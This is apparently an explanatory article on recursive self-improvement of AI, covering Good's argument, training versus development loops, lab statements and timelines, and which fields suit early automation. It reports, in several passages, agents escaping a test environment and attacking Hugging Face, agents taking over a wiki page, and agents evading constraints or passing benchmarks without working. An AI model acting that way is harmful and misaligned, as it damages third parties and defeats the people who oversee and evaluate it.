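# Recursive self-improvement of AI: which areas could come first, and what the frontier labs say

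## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round of development. In "full" RSI, an AI would design and build its successor without any human work. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers and a few computer scientists. Since 2025, the frontier labs (companies that train models at or near the most capable level) have applied the term to their own work, though not all of them mean the same thing by it.

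### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The essay grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to his note reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which could design better ones in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

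If a machine beats every person at every mental task, as the definition requires, it is hard to dispute that it would also beat every engineer at engineering. But the definition does not settle whether people can build such a machine. Good thought it more likely than not that they would do so within the twentieth century, a forecast now listed on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions. The gains also might not continue. Each machine might design a better one but find the next improvement harder than the last, so that progress levels off without an intelligence explosion.

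In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove mathematically that the rewrite will help. The program need not be more capable than people at the start. In practice such proofs are extremely hard to construct, as Schlak (2026) explains in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*. Good had mentioned the problem of control only in a proviso, but Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made it a main subject. His work in the 2000s and 2010s turned RSI into a central concern of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the same worry in a book.

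*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes RSI as a feedback process in technological development. This process can involve a whole research organisation, including its people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, and the labs also discuss RSI in this form. Many people still picture a single program editing its own source code, as the Gödel machine suggests, but Good's argument does not require that.

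### How a frontier model is made

A large language model uses an enormous set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. To make a model, a lab first collects text, code, images, and examples that it pays specialists to write. Staff filter out duplicates and low-quality material. Models can already help by writing new examples, known as synthetic data, and by scoring existing ones.

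The next stage is pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across the whole collection. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer a little more likely. A run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, so small efficiency gains are worth a lot of money. AI contributes mostly through code and design. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini models to propose algorithms and automatic tests to select the good ones. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI新焦点* (2026), the company applied it to data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training itself. Anthropic, in a text quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), gives the example of a method four times as efficient, which lets a lab train a model with 25 units of computing power (compute) instead of 100, or use the full 100 to train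 a model that would once have needed 400.

After pre-training, the lab improves the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier may be a test suite, a proof checker or another model, and models can also write the tasks. Testers then evaluate the model's abilities and check for dangerous or dishonest behaviour. AI does part of this evaluation. For example, Anthropic has its model Claude judge whether a coding session succeeded.

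All these steps depend on infrastructure, meaning the clusters of chips and the software that keeps a run going when parts of it fail. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped monitor and debug the training that produced the finished model.

Someone also has to decide what to try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research and development (AI R&D) into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Agent use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' text. Share of text understates the importance of planning, because even the most important decisions take few words. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people set research priorities and judge which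 results to pursue.

### The training loop and the development loop

AI can feed back into these steps in two ways. In the training loop, a model gets better at a task by learning from data or attempts that it produced itself. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey of such methods, reduces the central pattern to generation, reward and optimisation: the model produces candidate answers, something scores them, and the scores update the model. In the development loop, AI does the engineering and research that produces the next model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same distinction. It calls better code and designs the narrowest form of RSI, treats data as a separate mechanism, and adds another in which many AI agents divide up the work and specialise.

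DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is about as pure a training loop as exists. It started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and learned by playing against itself until it could beat the strongest programs at all three. But it was no use to the people building its successors, because it could not write code, read a paper or suggest an experiment, and more self-play would not have changed that.

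Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of the development loop. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, found the single debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company says this would normally take two to three days. The fix sped up work on the next model, but it didn't change Claude's weights or help with any task where a training loop was stuck for lack of a good verifier. A lab could do its engineering ten times faster and still have no reliable way to score a research plan.

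A gain in the training loop can carry over to the development loop if the model has practised a skill that AI development needs. For example, a model that practises on programming tasks, with tests to check its attempts, becomes a better programmer, and AI labs need a lot of programming.

### Has it begun?

In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in today's systems. According to gentic.news' *OpenAI Signals Recursive Self-Improvement Is Emerging Now*, the company offered no evidence at the time and meant that AI is accelerating the development of AI. That is the weak sense of the term. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a strong sense, which requires a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says "We are not there yet" by that definition.

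In these statements, the two companies use the term RSI differently but don't disagree about the facts. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that by the spring of 2026, models were writing or co-writing around 80 percent of the code at both OpenAI and Anthropic, while people still chose the goals. OpenAI called this RSI, while Anthropic reserved the term for a stage neither company had reached. OpenAI's usage is inconsistent, though. Its September post uses the stronger sense when it refers to "progress toward RSI" and says that nobody at the company yet knows how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI".

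If the weak sense is read loosely, RSI began some time ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports. One could even count chip-design software that runs on chips designed with older software. But the broader the definition, the less it matters that RSI has already begun.

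Good's idea lies between these readings. His argument requires each improved system to be better at making further improvements, whether or not people help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this as the defining feature and warns that growing AI participation does not by itself demonstrate it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew a similar distinction in 2015. His labels are confusing. "Weak RSI" optimises performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while "strong RSI" improves the capacity to improve. A human team could take part in Yampolskiy's strong RSI, but not in Anthropic's.

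A lab that announces "RSI has begun" could mean any of several things, each requiring different evidence. To show that AI speeds up development, the lab would have to compare the pace of work with and without it. To show a recursive gain, it would have to give an old and a new system the same improvement task and budget, and find that the new one does better. To show full autonomy, it would have to produce a better successor without people taking part. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26 percent of its model R&D, meaning that it could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under supervision. This supports the claim of acceleration, but it doesn't show whether there is a recursive gain, and it counts against full autonomy.

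Speed and autonomy don't always increase together. An AI that took ten years to build its successor without human help would meet Anthropic's definition but cause little alarm. A lab where people only chose research directions could work many times faster than it does now and still not meet that definition.

### A ladder with five levels

Several groups have tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. The one that drew most attention is *The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement*, a preprint by Duan and 34 other Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. It appeared on September 10, 2026. As The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) summarise it, the scale tracks how much of the improvement process the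 AI controls:

| Level | What the AI controls |
|---|---|
| 1 | Execution: it carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Strategy: it diagnoses its weak spots and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Experience: it decides what the model learns next |
| 4 | Adaptation: it decides how the system changes after deployment |
| 5 | The improvement process itself, which it can redesign and hand on to successors |

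Level 5 is not the same as full RSI. Under the preprint's definition, people can still set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant resources and veto a release at Level 5. The levels also don't measure speed, so a slow and weak system could reach Level 5.

Other scales cut the territory differently. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) has only three levels above a fixed workflow and reserves the name RSI for the highest. Its notation makes the boundary exact. Write Aₖ for the agent at stage k, Eₖ for the experience gathered up to that stage, and U for the updater, the procedure that turns experience into a better agent. In mere "self-evolution" the updater never changes:

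Aₖ₊₁ = U₀(Aₖ, Eₖ)

In RSI a further procedure, Γ, first revises the updater, and the revised version then does the updating:

Uₖ = Γ(Uₖ₋₁, Eₖ₋₁), and then Aₖ₊₁ = Uₖ(Aₖ, Eₖ)

AlphaZero belongs with the first equation. It improved enormously, and the learning algorithm that improved it stayed exactly as DeepMind had written it.

The preprint sorts 491 research papers by the five-level ladder and puts 75.4 percent of them at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9 percent, about 29 papers, at Level 5. These figures count publications, which may differ from what the labs do in private. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) places most current systems at Levels 2 and 3. The labs' own descriptions fit the lower levels better. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, which closely matches the definition of Level 1. Anthropic reached Level 2 in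 an experiment published in April 2026, when Claude agents designed every experiment in a safety project whose question and scoring people had fixed. Models that generate their own training material partly reach Level 3, at least when they also choose what to practise.

The few systems at Level 5 are research prototypes. In the Duan preprint's terms, a system is structurally recursive if it can revise its own improver, and the recursion is effective only if the revised improver does a better job. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) collects some of the rare tests of whether it does. In a system called HyperAgents, the component that proposes changes can also change itself. On one task, designing the reward signal for a four-legged robot, the system scored 0.372 when that component could change itself and 0.213 when the researchers held it fixed, over five runs each.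 This is evidence of effective recursion, though on a narrow task and a small sample.

The research agent AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself, with gains on tasks it had not seen before, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026). Nobody has shown that the later versions are better at producing the next one. One experiment tested this directly by having an evolved agent run the outer loop, which produces the new versions, in place of the human-designed driver. The evolved agent scored 0.780 against the human design's 0.782 over three runs, and the experimenters called the result inconclusive.

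## What have the frontier labs said they are building, and by when?

Anthropic and OpenAI have described in detail how they use AI to build AI, and OpenAI has set dates for its goals. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have said less. The statements include aims, forecasts, warnings and claims about what existing systems can do, which are not equally reliable. A company knows its own aims, but its forecasts can be as wrong as anyone's, and outsiders can rarely check what it says about its internal work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) that the evidence on automated AI R&D came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

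### Anthropic

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's main statement on the subject, gives no date for full recursive self-improvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, published the statement in June 2026. Its timeline of work at Anthropic ends with a stage called "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?", in which AI agents build and train models themselves.

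Anthropic wrote in the essay that, if the recent trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. For the longer term, Clark and Favaro describe three possible futures.

In the first future, progress stalls, perhaps because more data and compute don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity run short. Clark and Favaro would still expect major changes as businesses put existing models to use. They include this future "for completeness" and think it unlikely, because every ability they can measure has so far kept improving.

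In the second, AI does much of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The steps that had not sped up would limit the overall pace, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. This is already happening at Anthropic, where staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

In the third, AI systems build their own successors, while people mostly oversee and check the work. The pace depends on compute and on how quickly the systems find ways to use it better. Clark and Favaro are especially unsure what would happen to alignment. The models might find solutions that people have missed, or small flaws in today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

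Anthropic thinks the evidence points towards the second future, which doesn't meet its definition of RSI because people still set the direction. But the essay leaves open how long people would keep doing so. If models later developed good research judgement, the second future would become the third.

Clark has been more specific in his personal newsletter. In October 2025 he wrote that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'", as Scientific American reported. By May 2026 he saw a 60 percent or greater chance that AI R&D would happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) called this a reluctant view and said he was not sure society was ready. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told TIME in early 2026 that RSI "in the broadest sense" was already happening, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*.

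Anthropic also wrote in the June essay that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier did the same and there were systems for checking that they had really stopped. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also need a way to detect cheating, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic could pause alone at once, but it argued that this would mostly change which company was in front. Quartz (2026) reported that Clark, speaking on CNN, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

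On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. In an earlier essay, he had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Amodei had changed his mind over the previous few months. According to the article, he no longer thought it was enough to invest in preventing risks, and wanted capabilities to advance slowly enough for that work to keep up.

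Amodei's most concrete warning concerned large groups of AI agents acting together. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His warning doesn't depend on full RSI, though he based the timing on the accelerating pace of AI development.

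Amodei asked democratic countries to agree on safety standards and to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, the one key step Anthropic said it would take by itself was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. This access could reveal unsafe practices, but it does not slow AI development.

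### OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders were talking about RSI a year before the company's long account of it. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, the researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop". Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains that he meant one model helps to generate training data for the next, so he was describing the training loop. OpenAI's later statements, including the June 2026 one about "early signs", mostly concern the development loop.

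In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, based on its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that handles clearly specified tasks assigned by people, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. In the results it published for the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows such help, and newer models may need less of it than a six-month average suggests. Still, people could not count on the intern to complete a task lasting several days without help.

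OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its March 2028 goal, an automated researcher that works on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. That would be a much bigger achievement than the intern, because people at OpenAI still choose the research questions themselves. It would not have to be full RSI. Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 is only months later, but it concerns AI that works without people.

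Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his own essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), on the same day. He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into RSI. He did not publish those results, so readers have to take this forecast largely on trust. He expects that in the next few years systems will make further jumps at least as large as recent ones, if development stays on its current path, and will increasingly drive their own development.

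Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". The company believes it could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but gives this lower priority because RSI and automated alignment research seem more urgent.

He also wrote that greatly accelerating AI research might not be the right choice for the field as a whole. In its other post, OpenAI similarly wrote that the benefits of automated research do not mean that "rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It wrote that the decision should depend on whether people can stay in control and on informed democratic choices.

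Pachocki is building towards automated research while doubting that anyone should rush to it. He argues that if the frontier is heading there, a lab that avoids it will fall behind its competitors and lose its influence over what happens. Because every other lab can reason the same way, he also wants coordinated slowdowns and mandatory safety standards. In his view, "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

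Safety is another argument for building the automated researcher, which could work on alignment. Aligned systems could also help defend computer networks against dangerous agents. But OpenAI acknowledges that safety research might not keep pace with the systems it is meant to control. Pachocki's stated goal is to automate research while keeping people in the improvement process, so OpenAI's plan differs from RSI as Anthropic defines it.

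### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

One of the earlier factual claims came from Google DeepMind, which announced in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made training more efficient for the models it runs on. This is a small closed loop, because the gain went into training the next models, but people chose the problem and decided what to do with the solution.

Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that it remained to be seen whether self-improvement could work without a human taking part, and that such a system would carry risks. In September he, Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei that AI development should be slower.

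Meta's best-known statement, a July 2025 letter by Mark Zuckerberg titled *Personal Superintelligence*, is older and vaguer. He wrote that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and called the improvement slow but undeniable. He gave no examples, so it is unclear whether he meant models learning from their own outputs, agents writing code for Meta's engineers, or something else.

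Musk has sounded keener on removing people from the process. In March 2026 he said of xAI's Grok models that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop", which ABC News contrasted with OpenAI's caution. He gave no measure of how much people still did. Six months later he replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei's company, Anthropic, is a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity.

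Researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance helped write the September 2026 preprint that proposed the five-level ladder. The preprint is a proposal by individual researchers and does not commit their employers to building a Level 5 system.

### Sakana AI and the start-ups

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has an RSI Lab with a four-phase plan. The company would first build models designed for agents, then use them to automate scientific research. In the third phase, agents would write, test and verify the code of the foundation models they run on. In the fourth, the company would make such systems available to countries and institutions that lack enormous computing clusters. The announcement gives no dates for these phases.

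The programme differs from others in its approach to compute. Sakana AI argues that Japan cannot match the largest American and Chinese clusters and must therefore find methods that learn from fewer attempts. Its ShinkaEvolve system, for example, needed only 150 samples to solve certain optimisation problems. It also found a new loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, for a type of model that divides work among specialised parts. Another system, ALE-Agent, won a programming contest against 804 human entrants.

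These results support the claim that clever search can save compute, but they are still some way from the third phase. The company's Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest. It keeps a family of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and it more than doubled its starting score on a test of software engineering. But the agents rewrite only the software around a language model, not the model itself. To reach the third phase, Sakana AI would have to show that agents can improve the model. Each test of that may require an expensive training run, so a small compute budget is a much bigger handicap.

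The company has reported failures so far, including agents that found ways around their constraints and "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment". It treats these failures as the central engineering problem of RSI, since a system that selects its own changes can select ones that only look good.

Investors have bet on RSI too. Schlak reported in July 2026 that companies working on self-improving AI were raising hundreds of millions in capital. Such a bet can make sense even if success is unlikely.

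### The employees' statement

On July 28, 2026, staff at the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The argument is that society may need a way to buy time, because AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research and nobody can predict how much this would accelerate progress. The obstacle, on this argument, is that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no one currently has the tools to slow the whole frontier together. Clark calls this a giant collective action problem in *Import AI 467*.

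The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total passed 1,200 within a day. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, as well as chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

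OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. It said that AI might one day accelerate frontier model development so much that the world would need to pace it, according to the response reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatures are good evidence that many people inside the labs take rapid automation seriously. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers and found similar concern. Those at the top companies worried most about automating their own job. Neither source shows how likely rapid automation is. The signatories agreed only that the risk is real, so both someone who gave it a 5 percent chance and someone who thought it almost certain could sign.

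### Is this marketing?

Critics have accused the labs of exaggerating how close RSI is in order to impress investors and customers, and of exaggerating the danger in order to win rules that hurt their competitors.

The companies had reasons to impress investors. Anthropic had recently reached a valuation of $1 trillion when it published its June essay, and observers expected OpenAI to go public soon. "RSI" is also a flexible term, so companies can use it to make ordinary progress sound momentous. The programmer Willison joked that it had become OpenAI's "new AGI", referring to artificial general intelligence, an older term that is just as flexible.

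David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, made the second charge before the June essay appeared. He accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", in which it used fear to encourage rules that would in effect ban cheaper open models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Futurism called the timing of the June essay convenient, because Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI company and a pause would suit whichever company was ahead. After Amodei's September essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the essay made the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

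Some of Anthropic's proposals fit this charge. Its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But she also asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. That law could block Anthropic's own products, since it makes some of the most advanced models. A large company may still find such a law easier to comply with than a small one would, so the proposal alone doesn't establish Anthropic's motive.

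Sacrifices a lab has already made are better evidence than its proposals. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it further restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2 percent.

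The loss was smaller than that figure suggests. OpenAI's researchers offset about 85 percent of the lost chip use by moving to other models, and the company began to release Astra by early September. The restrictions disrupted one line of work but did little to reduce total training. OpenAI therefore argues that any plan to slow AI progress must consider where the freed compute goes.

The labs have also disclosed things that would not help a sales pitch. OpenAI wrote that it does not know how to reach full RSI safely, and Pachocki reported that one of the company's main methods for monitoring models is becoming less reliable. Clark publicised a study in which AI agents failed to produce good original research, and called it a "somewhat bearish signal on short recursive self-improvement timelines", even though it was evidence against his own forecast. However, Kahn reported evidence that another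 group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had failed to disclose the incident.

These warnings have not clearly helped the labs politically. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. People who believe the warnings are also angry at the labs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry days before Amodei's essay and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

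The charge that these statements are marketing is strongest against promises that have not yet required any sacrifice, such as Anthropic's conditional offer to pause, and against milestones that a company both defines and grades, such as OpenAI's research intern. It is weaker against the admissions of failure and the interrupted training. It is also of little help in judging whether RSI is near, because a company can profit from a true prediction.

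### The positions compared

The labs define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. For comparison, the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (November 2026) uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI and notes that "recursive self-improvement" often means full automation, with no human intervention needed. The table contains no official company date for RSI in that sense of full automation. A dash means that the statements described above do not cover the point.

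| Lab | Meaning given to RSI or self-improvement | Area described as most advanced | Date given | Stated attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI designs and develops its successor fully autonomously | Coding and well-specified experiments | None from the company; Clark personally gives at least 60 percent by the end of 2028 | Wants a slowdown; would expect to pause if others verifiably did |
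| OpenAI | Varies, from AI speeding up AI development to "full RSI" | Coding and fixing research infrastructure | Research intern by September 2026, announced as reached; automated researcher by March 2028 | Pursues RSI with people involved; doubts that rapid RSI is necessarily desirable |
| Google DeepMind | AI improves the training of the models it runs on | Algorithm design | — | Hassabis is unsure the loop can close without people and supports a slower pace |
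| Meta | AI systems improve themselves, with no method specified | — | — | Zuckerberg welcomed early signs in 2025 |
| xAI | People play a shrinking part in improving each model | — | — | Musk seemed eager in March 2026 and backed a slowdown in September |
| Sakana AI | Agents write, test and verify the code of their own foundation models | Efficient search for better programs and agents | — | Wants RSI on modest compute, with open publication |

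## What makes an area of work suited to early self-improvement?

AI improves much faster in some kinds of work than in others. Five conditions help explain why many researchers expect self-improvement in programming well before fields like biology: software can check the results, feedback arrives within seconds or hours, each attempt costs little, the work is entirely digital, and success helps build better AI.

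### The five conditions

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a training run makes far too many attempts for people to grade. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because anyone who can verify solutions can build a practice environment. Wei calls this rule of thumb "verifier's law". He co-created OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and now works at Meta, according to Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*. Ease of verification can vary even within a task. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers immediately, but an obscure name takes more work. An automatic check can also be incomplete, in which case a model may learn to pass it without doing the task.

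The speed of feedback determines how many rounds of learning fit into a given period. A coding agent that gets its test results after a minute can try 1,440 fixes a day, one after another. If each result took a week, the agent would get 52 tries a year. Running many attempts in parallel helps, but a model still has to wait for results before it can learn from them.

Cost also limits the number of attempts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), a small language model produced about 61,000 answers in roughly three hours on one machine with eight chips. By contrast, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to produce a single paper. At that budget, 61,000 attempts would cost more than $180 million.

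Digital work is easy to repeat. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that a practice environment has to be "resettable" so that the model can start again (quoted in Willison, 2025). Software can return to its exact starting state in moments, and thousands of copies can run at once. When a robot drops a glass, someone has to clean up before it can try again. Digital work can still be slow or expensive, as pre-training shows.

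The remaining condition is that success helps to build better AI. Programming meets this condition, whereas AlphaZero's board games met only the other four.

The conditions don't matter equally to both loops. Automatic checks, quick feedback and low cost matter most to the training loop, which needs a great many scored attempts. Usefulness to AI development connects an area to the development loop. Digital work suits both loops, because attempts are easy to repeat and an agent can do the whole job on a computer. The development loop can work with weaker checks, since a person can review important results. In the case of the crashing training jobs, the engineer needed only one correct diagnosis from Claude.

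### Which areas meet them?

Leaders at the labs give similar reasons for expecting coding to come early. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said it was easier to see how AI would automate coding and mathematics, partly because their output is verifiable. He said natural science was much harder because you won't necessarily know whether a chemical compound you have built is correct (transcript from A Letter a Day). In the same session, Amodei put more weight on usefulness. He expected AI's growing ability to write code and do research to create a self-improvement loop, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026).

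AI research is relevant to this argument because so much of it is programming. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the work as largely finding optimisations in complex software and designing and testing experiments, much of which is software engineering. Choosing what to investigate is different, so the table below rates research judgement separately. The ratings show how well each area suits early self-improvement, not how good AI already is at it.

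| Area | Automatic check | Speed and cost of an attempt | Wholly digital? | Helps build AI? | Rating and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Good: tests, though they can miss poor design | Seconds to hours; cheap | Yes | Directly | High: meets all five conditions well |
| Tuning of training code | Very good: measured speed and correctness | Minutes to hours on small models; costly at full scale | Yes | Directly | High: a clear score and an immediate use |
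| AI research judgement | Poor: no agreed score for a good question | Days to months; often costly | Yes | Directly | Low: very useful, but hard to practise |
| Mathematics | Very good for formal proofs; poor for choosing problems | Seconds to hours; mostly cheap | Yes | Mostly indirectly | Medium: ideal for practice, less direct use to a lab |
| Chip design | Good in simulation; incomplete until the chip exists | Hours in simulation; months and large sums to manufacture | Until manufacture | Yes, after a delay | Medium: useful, but the full cycle is slow |
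| Robotics | Partial: simulators differ from the real world | Fast in simulation; slow and costly on machines | No | Little at present | Low: real practice needs hardware |
| Laboratory biology | Partial: instruments measure only some of what matters | Often days or longer; uses up materials | No | Very little | Low: slow feedback and little use to AI labs |

Tuning training code is the clearest case. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while the code still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A lab could use the same skill on its real training code, although a gain on a small model may shrink or disappear at full scale.

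In the least suited areas, more intelligence would not remove some of the delays. Anthropic points out that intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Hyperdimensional suggests that robots may still need large amounts of data on human perception, which automated AI researchers could not collect.

Mathematics gives a model nearly perfect practice, but skill at it is of limited direct help to an AI lab. Better research judgement would help a lab enormously, but a model has very little to practise it on. If skill at mathematics and code carried over to judgement, labs could improve a model's judgement by training it on mathematics and code.

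### Does skill carry over to open-ended tasks?

Open-ended tasks have no reference answer and no reliable automatic score. Most experiments on transfer start with an easier case, training a model on one kind of checkable question and testing it on another.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning with the versions they started from. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 percentage points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on questions from areas such as medicine, law and finance. Because the 18 models differed in many other ways, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems of a single kind. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse at the medical, legal and financial questions.

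Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found wider transfer, but it depended on the training method. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own attempts when the final answer was correct, raised its average score from 45.7 to 53.2 on four tests of skills such as conversation, common sense and following instructions. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions also improved its mathematics, but lowered that average to 29.0 at best.

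The two studies may disagree because they began with different models. Huan and colleagues used a model straight from pre-training, which scored only 10.0 on a test of conversational questions. Such a model still has to learn basic habits, such as giving an answer in the expected form, so part of its gain may not come from better reasoning. Hu and colleagues mostly began with models that had already learned those habits. In both studies, nearly all the tests used questions with right answers.

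The experiment by Yin and colleagues comes closer to open-ended work. They trained a raw model with 4 billion weights, separately varying the questions it practised on and the scorer of its answers. The scorer was either a verifier, which compared the final answer with the correct one, or a reward model, a second AI model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Every run used 5,000 questions and the same learning algorithm. MATH500 is a mathematics test, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to open-ended requests over those of a reference model.

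| Practice questions | Scored by | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | — | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
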